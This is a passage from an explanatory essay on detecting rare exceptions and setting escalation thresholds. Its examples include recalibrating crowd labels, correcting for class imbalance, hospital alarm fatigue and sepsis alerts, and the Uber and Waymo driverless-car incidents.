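Recalibrating each labeller's answers made the misses much worse. One reason is that a calibrated labeller who is unsure should stay close to the base rate of 20%, and any answer below 50% counts as "normal". Averaging the answers doesn't fix this, because it doesn't add up the evidence. Suppose two labellers with independent evidence each say 40%. Each has raised the odds from 1:4 to 2:3, a factor of 2.67. Applying that factor twice gives a probability of 64%, but the average of their answers is still 40%. The crowd's labels showed this kind of error. Roughly three-quarters of the images with an average label between about 29% and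 43% were blasts.

Recalibrating the average corrected most of this, and the correction improved as the crowd grew. When α is positive, recalibration keeps the images in the same order, so it gives the same yes-or-no labels as lowering the threshold on the original average. In effect, the researchers used the feedback images to find how low the threshold should be.

With both feedback mixes, expected calibration error was lowest for the labels recalibrated twice and highest for those recalibrated only per person. But per-person recalibration raised the crowd's accuracy from 88.3% to 96.7% in the companion paper's DiagnosUs experiment, where half of all images were blasts. At that base rate, recalibration moves an unsure labeller's answer towards 50%, so the answer has little effect on which side of the threshold the average falls on.

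### What the neural networks learned

Epping and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on each type of label and tested them against the specialists' answers on images left out of training. The networks largely repeated the crowd's pattern of errors. They missed more blasts when their labels came from people who had seen 20% blasts in their feedback than when the labels came from people who had seen 50%. In the 20% group, the networks with the fewest misses were again those trained on labels recalibrated twice.

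The networks avoided some of the mistakes in their training labels. With 20% feedback, yes-or-no labels missed 28% of blasts, and the networks trained on them missed 24%. In one of the companion paper's experiments, which used balanced images and only five answers per image, the labels were 73.5% accurate and the networks were 81.1% accurate. A network can average out random mistakes because they follow no pattern. It has more trouble with mistakes that labellers share, since cells that many people miss are likely to look alike.

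With every set of labels, the networks' probabilities were less well calibrated than the labels they were trained on. A company that wants to escalate cases above a given probability would therefore have to recalibrate the model too.

A company without specialists' answers could easily overlook the blasts that the crowd missed. A network that reproduced the crowd's labels perfectly would miss 28% of blasts, but it would appear to miss none if the company tested it on labels from the same crowd.

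The experiment covers one task with two mixes of feedback, so content moderation or fraud detection might give quite different numbers. The researchers started with a balanced collection and showed each normal cell in four orientations to bring the share of blasts down to 20%. The false-alarm rates therefore come from only 150 different normal cells.

### Training on a set enriched with exceptions

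Developers can change the base rate in a classifier's training set, much as DiagnosUs changed it for people, by collecting more exceptions, discarding routine cases, duplicating exceptions or generating artificial ones. They then need to apply Elkan's correction to adjust the classifier's probabilities for the real base rate.

The correction follows from Bayes' rule. Enrichment changes the prior odds (those implied by the base rate) but leaves the evidence in each case alone, so

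deployed odds = training odds × (deployed prior odds / training prior odds)

The classifier from the earlier example, trained on equal numbers of exceptions and routine cases, gives a refund request a 90% chance of being an exception. The training odds are therefore 9 to 1, and the training prior odds are 1 to 1. If one request in a thousand is an exception in deployment, the deployed prior odds are 1 to 999. The deployed odds are then 9 × 1/999, or 9 to 999, which is a probability of about 0.9%.

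Counting cases gives the same answer. In the balanced set, requests with this score include nine exceptions for every routine case. The real stream has 999 times as many routine cases per exception, so requests with this score include nine exceptions for every 999 routine cases.

In log-odds, this correction is the recalibration formula with α = 1 and β equal to the logarithm of the ratio of prior odds, here −6.9. The same correction applies to the crowd's labels. A recalibration fitted to feedback images that are half blasts assumes a base rate of 50%, so for images with 20% blasts the odds should be divided by four. Epping and colleagues do not describe this correction, but these labels were still the best calibrated of the four types.

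Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) give an indirect check of the formula in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They trained logistic regression models on simulated patients, using the original data and sets balanced in three ways. For an outcome with a base rate of 1%, the formula gives a β of −4.6 for a balanced model. The median measured value was −4.5 or lower for every balancing method. Re-estimating β on the original training data corrected the average prediction in nearly every case.

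They mainly conclude that balancing wasn't worthwhile. It did not improve AUROC, and discarding routine cases often lowered it. In a case study of ovarian tumours, of which about 20% were malignant, a model trained on the original data caught only about 30% of malignant tumours at a threshold of 50%. Lowering the threshold to 19% gave results similar to balancing, with 69% to 75% of malignant tumours caught. Elkan had already recommended training on unbalanced data and then choosing the threshold based on how harmful each kind of error is.

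This is a strong argument against rearranging a fixed set of data, at least for logistic regression. It applies less to collecting more exceptions, which gives the classifier new information.

Balancing also doesn't harm decisions if the developer sets the threshold correctly. Correcting the scores for balancing would keep the cases in the same order, so the developer can convert the threshold instead. For the refund company, which should escalate above 0.1%, the equivalent threshold on the balanced classifier is exactly 50%. That is the usual default, so the default works here even though the classifier's probabilities are far too high. If a miss were only as bad as 100 reviews, the threshold would be 1% in the real stream and 91% on the balanced classifier, and the default would escalate far too often.

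### When the correction fails

The correction, like the ROC curve's independence of the base rate, depends on the kinds of cases within each class staying the same. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker point out in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* that this requires choosing training cases by their class alone. Discarding routine cases at random meets this requirement, but adding only the frauds that were easiest to find violates it.

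Artificial exceptions can also break the assumption. SMOTE, a popular method, makes new examples by interpolating between existing rare ones. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) applied the correction to models trained this way on five datasets. The average calibration error did not improve (0.090 before and 0.096 after), but recalibrating on real cases held out from training reduced it to 0.026. Liu hypothesizes that interpolation changes what the rare class looks like.

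Matched pairs of exceptions and look-alikes cause a similar problem. If look-alikes make up half of the routine cases in training but only 1% of those in the real stream, they are overrepresented by a factor of 50. The corrected odds of an exception will be about 50 times too low for a request that resembles them.

Small errors in the classifier's probabilities also matter more after the correction. If the training set is balanced and the real base rate is 0.1%, the correction turns a score of 99% into 9% and a score of 99.9% into 50%. Few classifiers are accurate enough at the top of their range to distinguish those two scores reliably.

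Small training sets make such errors more likely. On a dataset with 70 routine cases for each rare one, Liu discarded routine cases until the classes were equal, which left about 50 training examples. Calibration error rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the lack of data, because another training set of the same size did equally badly. But that set was also balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of having few examples from that of the wrong base rate.

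A developer who does not know the real base rate can estimate it from unlabelled cases using a method from Saerens and colleagues. The developer corrects every score using a first guess at the rate, takes the average corrected probability as the next guess, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. In their simulation, the estimate averaged 14.7% when the true base rate was 10%. That was close enough to raise accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% using the true rate. But an error of a few percentage points would make the estimate useless for the refund company, whose base rate is 0.1%.

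The safest fix is to recalibrate on labelled cases from the real stream, as Liu did, but this needs enough exceptions to fit the correction and may not fully work. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of SMOTE, cites simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration could not always undo the damage from balancing.

Recalibration also depends on correct labels. If labellers miss half of all exceptions at random, the base rate estimated from their labels will be half the true one, and the corrected probabilities will be about half what they should be. A specialist could find the error by rechecking a sample, and the developer could then double the base rate. If the labellers all miss the same kind of exception, the classifier learns to treat that kind as routine. Changing the base rate won't fix this, so someone has to find those cases and relabel them.

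## Hospital alarms and sepsis alerts

Flagging an exception helps only if somebody responds. Hospital staff hear so many false or unimportant alarms that they often respond slowly or not at all, a problem they call alarm fatigue. Psychologists use the term "cry-wolf effect" for the weaker response that follows repeated false alarms in any setting.

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a death that brought alarm fatigue to public attention in 2010. A monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

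### A month of alarms in intensive care

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse looking after two patients would hear an alarm about every four minutes from those patients alone.

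Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm disturbances and judged 88.8% of them false, which means the alarms had a precision of about 11%. One patient produced 45% of the alarms because the heartbeat signal was too weak in most of the leads, the electrical views of the heart that a monitor records. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

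| Alarm | Sound at this hospital | Alarms checked | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Three beeps, repeating | 158 | 68% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | Three beeps, repeating | 792 | 33% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Three beeps, repeating | 3,861 | 13% |
| Pause | Two beeps | 2,239 | 12% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | Two beeps | 4,361 | 5% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | Two beeps | 1,260 | 3% |

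Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts in the lower chambers of the heart, and guidelines advise against drug treatment in hospital for episodes under 30 seconds. One patient had 334 true alarms for it, but an implanted device ended every episode. The other patients had 168 true alarms, and only 12 of these were for episodes of 30 seconds or more. Leaving out the 334 but counting false alarms, about one ventricular tachycardia alarm in 300 was for an episode that long.

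### How cautious limits add up

Each alarm limit can look sensible by itself. A missed cardiac arrest is far worse than a wasted trip to the bedside, so the escalation threshold should be low. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, manufacturers choose settings with low specificity and accept a high false-alarm rate.

A hospital monitor applies many alarm limits to the same patient. Suppose it has 20 and the patient harmlessly crosses each one every three hours, which makes 160 false alarms a day. A 21st limit would add eight more a day, but it would help only in emergencies that the first 20 miss. There may be few of those, since a patient in serious trouble often crosses several limits at once.

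Someone who sets alarm thresholds one at a time can also underestimate the harm of a false alarm by counting only the nurse's time. If a false alarm also slows the nurse's response to the next alarm, perhaps for a different patient, it does more harm than that estimate, and the threshold should be higher.

The San Francisco hospital had set some of its monitor alarms to sound more often than the manufacturer recommended. It had turned on the audible alarm for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and lowered the upper limit for heart rate from 150 to 130 beats a minute. One patient had persistent atrial fibrillation and an average heart rate of 130 to 135. Nobody adjusted the settings for this patient, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour over a six-day stay.

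Other alarms no longer served their original purpose. The largest group, 854,901 alarms, was for premature heartbeats. Manufacturers developed these alarms when doctors treated such beats with drugs, but a trial published in 1989 found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. The hospital had silenced these alarms, though they still appeared on the screen.

Wearable sensors create similar problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mainly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies and positive effects in 14. In some cases staff had deliberately disabled the alarms.

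### The Epic Sepsis Model

One way to reduce false alarms is to combine many measurements into a single score. Epic, which supplies electronic health records, did this for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. It released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen.

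In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* puts the chance that a patient with an alert had sepsis at 12%, not quite double the chance for a patient chosen at random.

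The alerts also added little to what doctors already knew. Of the 6,971 stays with an alert, only 183 involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The two sets of results differ partly because each side defined and timed sepsis differently. According to the Michigan researchers, Epic had built the model to predict sepsis at the point when clinicians recognised it. The researchers used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. This is the fairer test of a warning system, because an alert is of little use once the doctor has started treatment. Later studies also found weak performance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support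 Tools* (2026) combined three evaluations, totalling 922,754 cases, and found an AUROC of 0.65.

### The second version of the model

Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. By August 2025 it was in use at 731 hospitals, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. For each health system, the researchers chose the threshold at which the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

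| Health system | Base rate of sepsis | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 4% | 20% |

An alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by about 15 at MetroHealth but only by five in Oregon. Precision is still higher in Oregon because sepsis is more than three times as common there. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could catch a very different share of cases.

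The 60% figure is also somewhat inflated. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If those patients count as misses, the catch rate falls to about 42%.

Two further evaluations ran the new model without showing its scores to staff. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) retrained the model for the Mass General Brigham hospitals and tested it on 198,494 visits. Its AUROC was 0.89, and at a threshold that caught 82% of sepsis cases, its precision was 11%.

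The more recent of the two, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (June 2026), shows how much the results depend on what evaluators count. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues ran the model, without retraining it, on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. When they counted each stay once, by its highest score, the AUROC was 0.86 and the precision 14.5%. When they assessed each hour's prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC averaged 0.62 and the precision 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

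Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting each stay once overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, this method uses the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores false alerts from earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, which leaves less time for a false alert. Hourly results are closer to what a nurse experiences, though they too depend on the choice of time window. Both Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues found smaller drops in performance when they assessed individual predictions, perhaps because their hospitals had retrained the model.

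Alerts with a precision of 4% are still worth checking under the threshold rule if missing a case is more than 25 times as bad as doing a check. That is plausible for sepsis when the check is brief, but the rule assumes that somebody checks every alert.

### Distrust or overload

Staff may ignore alarms because they have learned that most are false and decide that responding isn't worth the effort. They may also get more alarms than they can attend to. Raising precision should help if the cause is distrust, even if the number of alarms stays the same, but overloaded staff need fewer alarms or less other work.

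Laboratory experiments give good evidence that people distrust unreliable alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none.

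Matching is a poor strategy, though a reasonable reaction to unreliable alarms. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Under the rule p > c/C, the best choice is likewise to answer either all of these alarms or none, unless something else distinguishes them. In a hospital, matching could do serious harm. If a sepsis model catches 60% of cases with a precision of 20%, and nurses act on a random fifth of its alerts, they will reach only 12% of the cases.

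Nurses can do better than choosing at random because they can check the patient. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested the value of such checks in four experiments with 256 people. The researchers varied the alarms' precision from 10% to 90% by changing how often real faults occurred, so less precise alarms did not have to be more frequent.

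When people could not check the alarms, most of those whose alarms were correct half the time or less ignored a significant number of them. Access to the underlying data greatly reduced this cry-wolf effect, even when checking took more effort. Since the alarms were no more precise, much of the effect must have come from uncertainty about individual alarms. But people responded differently when they had another task to do at the same time, which suggests that overload matters too.

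Evidence from a real clinic is harder to interpret. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed about 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, received by 112 primary care clinicians in New York (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*). With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients or visits made no detectable difference.

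These results fit reminder overload better than general overwork, but the study was observational. A reminder that a clinician ignores may well appear again at the next visit, so low acceptance could cause the repeats as well as result from them.

Ancker and colleagues also tested whether clinicians gradually stop noticing a new reminder. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. But in another study they cite, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

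People can also ignore alerts without feeling tired of them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, one participant said that staff did not rely on the ineffective alerts from their records system, "so there's no fatigue involved". This sounds like settled distrust. The nurses in the 2010 case, who did not recall hearing the alarms, fit the overload explanation better. A hospital that counts only unanswered alarms cannot tell distrust from overload.

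### Delays, tiers and wider limits

Short delays can remove many alarms for events that end by themselves. The monitors Drew and colleagues studied sounded for ventricular tachycardia after six fast beats in a row, which takes less than four seconds. Waiting until an episode had lasted ten seconds would have cut the true alarms by 85%, from 168 to 25. It would have kept the alarms for all 12 episodes of 30 seconds or more, all of which were life-threatening. A 30-second delay would have removed still more alarms, but the researchers rejected it as too extreme because staff would have lost half a minute in each of those 12 emergencies.

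The right delay depends on the condition. In the hospital's cardiac unit, monitors gave 6,196 alarms for changes in the ST segment, a part of the heartbeat trace that can shift when the heart muscle is short of blood. Doctors diagnose a temporary shortage only if the change lasts at least a minute, and 9% of these alarms lasted that long. A one-minute delay would therefore have removed about 91% of them.

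These are calculations from recorded data, not results from wards that introduced the delays. An analysis by Welch, cited by Drew and colleagues, has the same limitation. It estimated that lengthening the delay from 5 to 15 seconds could have cut alarms by 70%, but it had no data on what happened to patients.

Evidence for wider limits has a similar gap. Drew and colleagues describe a study of 317 patients in which Burgess and others looked for the limits that would minimise nuisance alarms, and chose an upper heart rate of 130 to 135. None of these patients had an adverse event in hospital, so the study could measure how many false alarms a limit would produce but not how many emergencies it would miss. Adjusting limits to each patient seems safer. For the patient with 211 alarms an hour, Drew and colleagues suggest raising the upper heart rate limit to 150 and changing the atrial fibrillation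 alarm to a silent message.

Tiered alarms use different sounds for different levels of urgency, but even the most urgent alarms can be mostly false. In the San Francisco data, only 18% of the checked alarms in the most urgent tier were true, compared with 7% in the tier below, so a nurse who hears three beeps still has good reason to expect a false alarm.

The hospital later moved accelerated ventricular rhythm to the silent tier. None of the 4,361 alarms for this rhythm had coincided with a cardiac or respiratory arrest, so the risk seems low. The researchers expected the change to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, only about 1% of the total. Hospitals would need many such changes before nurses noticed much difference.

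Better detection could reduce false alarms without making the monitor less sensitive. In 91% of the false asystole alarms, a heartbeat was plainly visible in at least one of the seven leads the monitor recorded, so an algorithm that checked all seven could have avoided most of these alarms. Delays and wider limits, by contrast, reduce false alarms by requiring an abnormality to last longer or be more extreme before the alarm sounds.

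Training staff has had a modest effect. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive-care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9% afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm and then dealing with its cause or telling a doctor. Even with the manual, the nurses silenced, ignored, disabled or were slow to answer more than half of the alarms.

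Many hospitals mute repeat sepsis alerts for several hours. Wong and colleagues estimated that muting for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, though precision would stay low. Tuttle and colleagues found a more serious drawback in their hourly analysis, where muting lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that patients who eventually develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early, and that muting then hides the alert that would have come at the right time.

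Staff never saw these alerts, so the study cannot show whether muting would delay treatment. A nurse who watched the patient closely after the early alert might notice the sepsis anyway, but one who dismissed the alert would get no further warning for eight hours, even if the patient's score kept rising.

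## Driverless cars in unusual road conditions

Like a hospital monitor, a driverless car's software has to trade false alarms against misses, but it has only seconds to act. Braking hard for a harmless object can cause a rear-end collision, while failing to brake for a person can kill them. The car can also escalate by stopping and asking a remote worker for help, but this takes time and may block the road.

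### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's records. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

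| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
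| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its label and previous positions, but whenever the label changed, it discarded those positions and treated the object as new. If the new label then stayed the same for a moment, the system predicted that an object labeled as a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. The system detected the woman in time but misinterpreted what it had detected. She was walking across the road, and a few successive positions would have shown this whatever the label.

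At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the pedestrian, but at 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. Avoiding her now required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g). Uber classed this as an emergency, in which the system delayed braking for one second. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the human operator could take over. Uber told investigators it added the delay because false alarms might cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

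After the pause, the system would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Braking that hard could not prevent it, so the system sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

In the Tempe crash, Uber's system paused for one of the last 1.2 seconds before impact. A pause that long would do little harm on some hospital monitors. Removing it alone would probably not have prevented the collision. Uber also limited how quickly the car could increase its braking, to an extra 5 m/s² of deceleration each second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once within these limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber later allowed, it would have been a little over 20 mph. To avoid hitting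 the pedestrian, the system needed a correct prediction several seconds earlier.

Uber later changed the system to keep an object's previous positions when its label changed, and to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. It also removed the pause and let the system brake hard to soften a collision it could not prevent. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber found no increase in hard braking for false emergencies. This is weak evidence about faster roads, because by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

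### The operator who was supposed to take over

Uber relied on the operator to deal with emergencies, but she was streaming a video on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety practices as a contributing factor.

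Earlier in the trip, the system alerted her that it was switching itself off, and she took control three seconds later. She could evidently respond to an alert, but one that came 0.2 seconds before impact was useless. Even an alert at the start of the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, would probably have come too late.

Psychologists had known for decades that people are poor at watching for rare events. In 1948 Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer that moved one step every second. In each half-hour, about 12 of its 1,800 movements were double jumps, which people had to spot. They missed roughly 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter later in the two-hour session. This drop in detection over time is called vigilance decline. It differs from the prevalence effect because it occurs even when the base rate stays the same.

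In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem. Designers automate a job partly because people are unreliable, then ask a person to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at monitoring, and they get little practice at the job before having to do it in the most difficult cases. Improving the machine can make this worse, because people are less likely to notice a failure when the automation seldom fails, according to research cited by the NTSB. Uber's cars had already driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times.

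The operator had put her phone in place before the car left the garage, so vigilance decline alone does not fully explain her behaviour. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of a system that usually works. That is plausible, but one driver's behaviour is not enough to separate the effect of complacency from ordinary rule-breaking.

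Uber could have discovered its operators' inattention earlier. Its cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. When testing resumed, it restored the second operator and installed cameras that alerted the driver and a supervisor whenever the driver looked away for several seconds. These measures address inattention directly, but they don't make the work more engaging. People who approve a coding agent's commands face the same difficulty.

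### A power cut in San Francisco

Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, runs taxis with no operator in the car. The cars make most decisions themselves and can request confirmation from a remote worker in uncertain cases. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights.

Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote workers for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. But so many requests for confirmation came at once that the remote workers fell behind. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer and added to the congestion.

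Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. The first few hours went fairly smoothly, but at about 5 pm the number of requests rose well above normal. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during the 11 hours, and more than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or emergency workers moved the others. Waymo attributes some of the stops to ordinary traffic or to congestion from the power cut. Neither account gives the number of requests or how long cars waited for an answer.

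*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. Most reports of stuck cars came between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. The city counted 42 incidents that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes the true number was much higher because its staff were too busy to record everything.

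Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

### When escalations arrive together

A company that plans its staffing from the average number of escalations implicitly assumes that exceptions occur independently. A power cut violates this assumption because it causes exceptions for many cars at the same time.

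Suppose 800 cars share a team of remote workers who can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car makes one request per hour of driving, or about 13 a minute across the fleet, and the team keeps up easily. In a power cut, each car makes one request for every 20 minutes of driving, which would produce 40 requests a minute if no car had to wait. The team can still answer only 20, so each car gets an answer once every 40 minutes on average. It spends 20 of those minutes driving and 20 waiting, so about half the fleet is stopped at any moment. Tripling the requests per hour of driving has raised the typical wait from seconds to 20 minutes.

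These numbers are invented, and the real situation could be worse because stopped cars get in one another's way. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis in images from the power cut were blocking others. Remote workers may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if their software treats each car separately.

As with hospital alarms, each extra request for help delays the response to others, and a waiting car may block an ambulance. The threshold for requesting help should therefore rise when many requests arrive at once. But cars would then cross more junctions while uncertain, which could cause collisions.

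Giving the cars more information is a better solution because it reduces the uncertainty itself. Waymo can now mark a region as having no power, so its cars have an explanation for dark traffic lights and make fewer requests. In the example, halving the requests would bring them back to roughly what the team could handle. One decision about a region can replace hundreds of separate confirmations, though a mistake would affect every car there.

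Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. The company said its confirmation rules dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller power cuts. A rule that produces a manageable number of requests from a small fleet can overwhelm the staff of a large one unless the company adds staff or changes the rule.

### Closed freeway lanes in California

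In November 2026, Waymo's cars kept driving when they should have stopped. Three entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In the same week, another appeared to try to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November because its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working.

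Waymo had already tried to fix this problem, but the November incidents show that its corrections were not enough. Similar incidents had led it to stop using freeways in May, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars for a software fix. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports at least 13 cases of cars driving into freeway construction zones before that recall. Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that freeway trips began to return in July.

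After the DMV's order, Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the United States but kept carrying passengers on city streets. By 28 November it had recalled 4,488 cars because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026). Waymo still had no final fix, and its cars remained off the freeways.

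A closed lane is a difficult exception because the same lane is usually open. In some of the earlier incidents, cars drove past ramp closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The software might have failed to detect the signs or misinterpreted them. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistakes, so a single fault can send several cars into the same closure.

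### What the 82% figure covers

Waymo has strong evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers on average. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June 2026, found 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same five metropolitan areas, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 crashes for Waymo and 1,026 for human drivers. There were 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, also supports a lower crash rate and covers about 50 million driverless miles.

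But an average over all miles depends mostly on common conditions. Suppose one mile in every 100,000 involves a construction closure. Waymo's 270 million miles would then include 2,700 of these. At the average human rate of about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 0.01 crashes in those 2,700 miles. If Waymo's cars were 100 times as dangerous as human drivers in these closures, they would have had about one crash there. That crash would change the overall reduction from 82.0% to 81.9%, which is too little to notice.

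The figure also leaves out dangerous mistakes that injure nobody. If a car drives through a construction zone and endangers road workers without hitting anyone, the trip adds to the mileage total but not to the crash count.

The 82% may not cover freeways, since an earlier version of Waymo's safety page said the comparison used human crash rates on surface streets, which exclude freeways. The latest analysis also ends more than four months before the November incidents. The analysis is good evidence for letting Waymo's cars operate on city streets, but the DMV had to decide whether they were safe near people working on freeways. Waymo describes its crash data as retrospective validation and says it uses other methods to decide whether its cars are ready for the road.

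### Finding and simulating rare scenes

Dangerous scenes occur too rarely on the road to provide enough examples, so developers collect the ones from test drives and create variations in simulation. Uber's operators could use a tablet to tag wrong reactions by the system and unusual events, such as a stopped school bus. When they took control of the car, they could also record whether the situation had been potentially hazardous. Tagging gives developers scenes to study, but it misses any that the operator doesn't notice.

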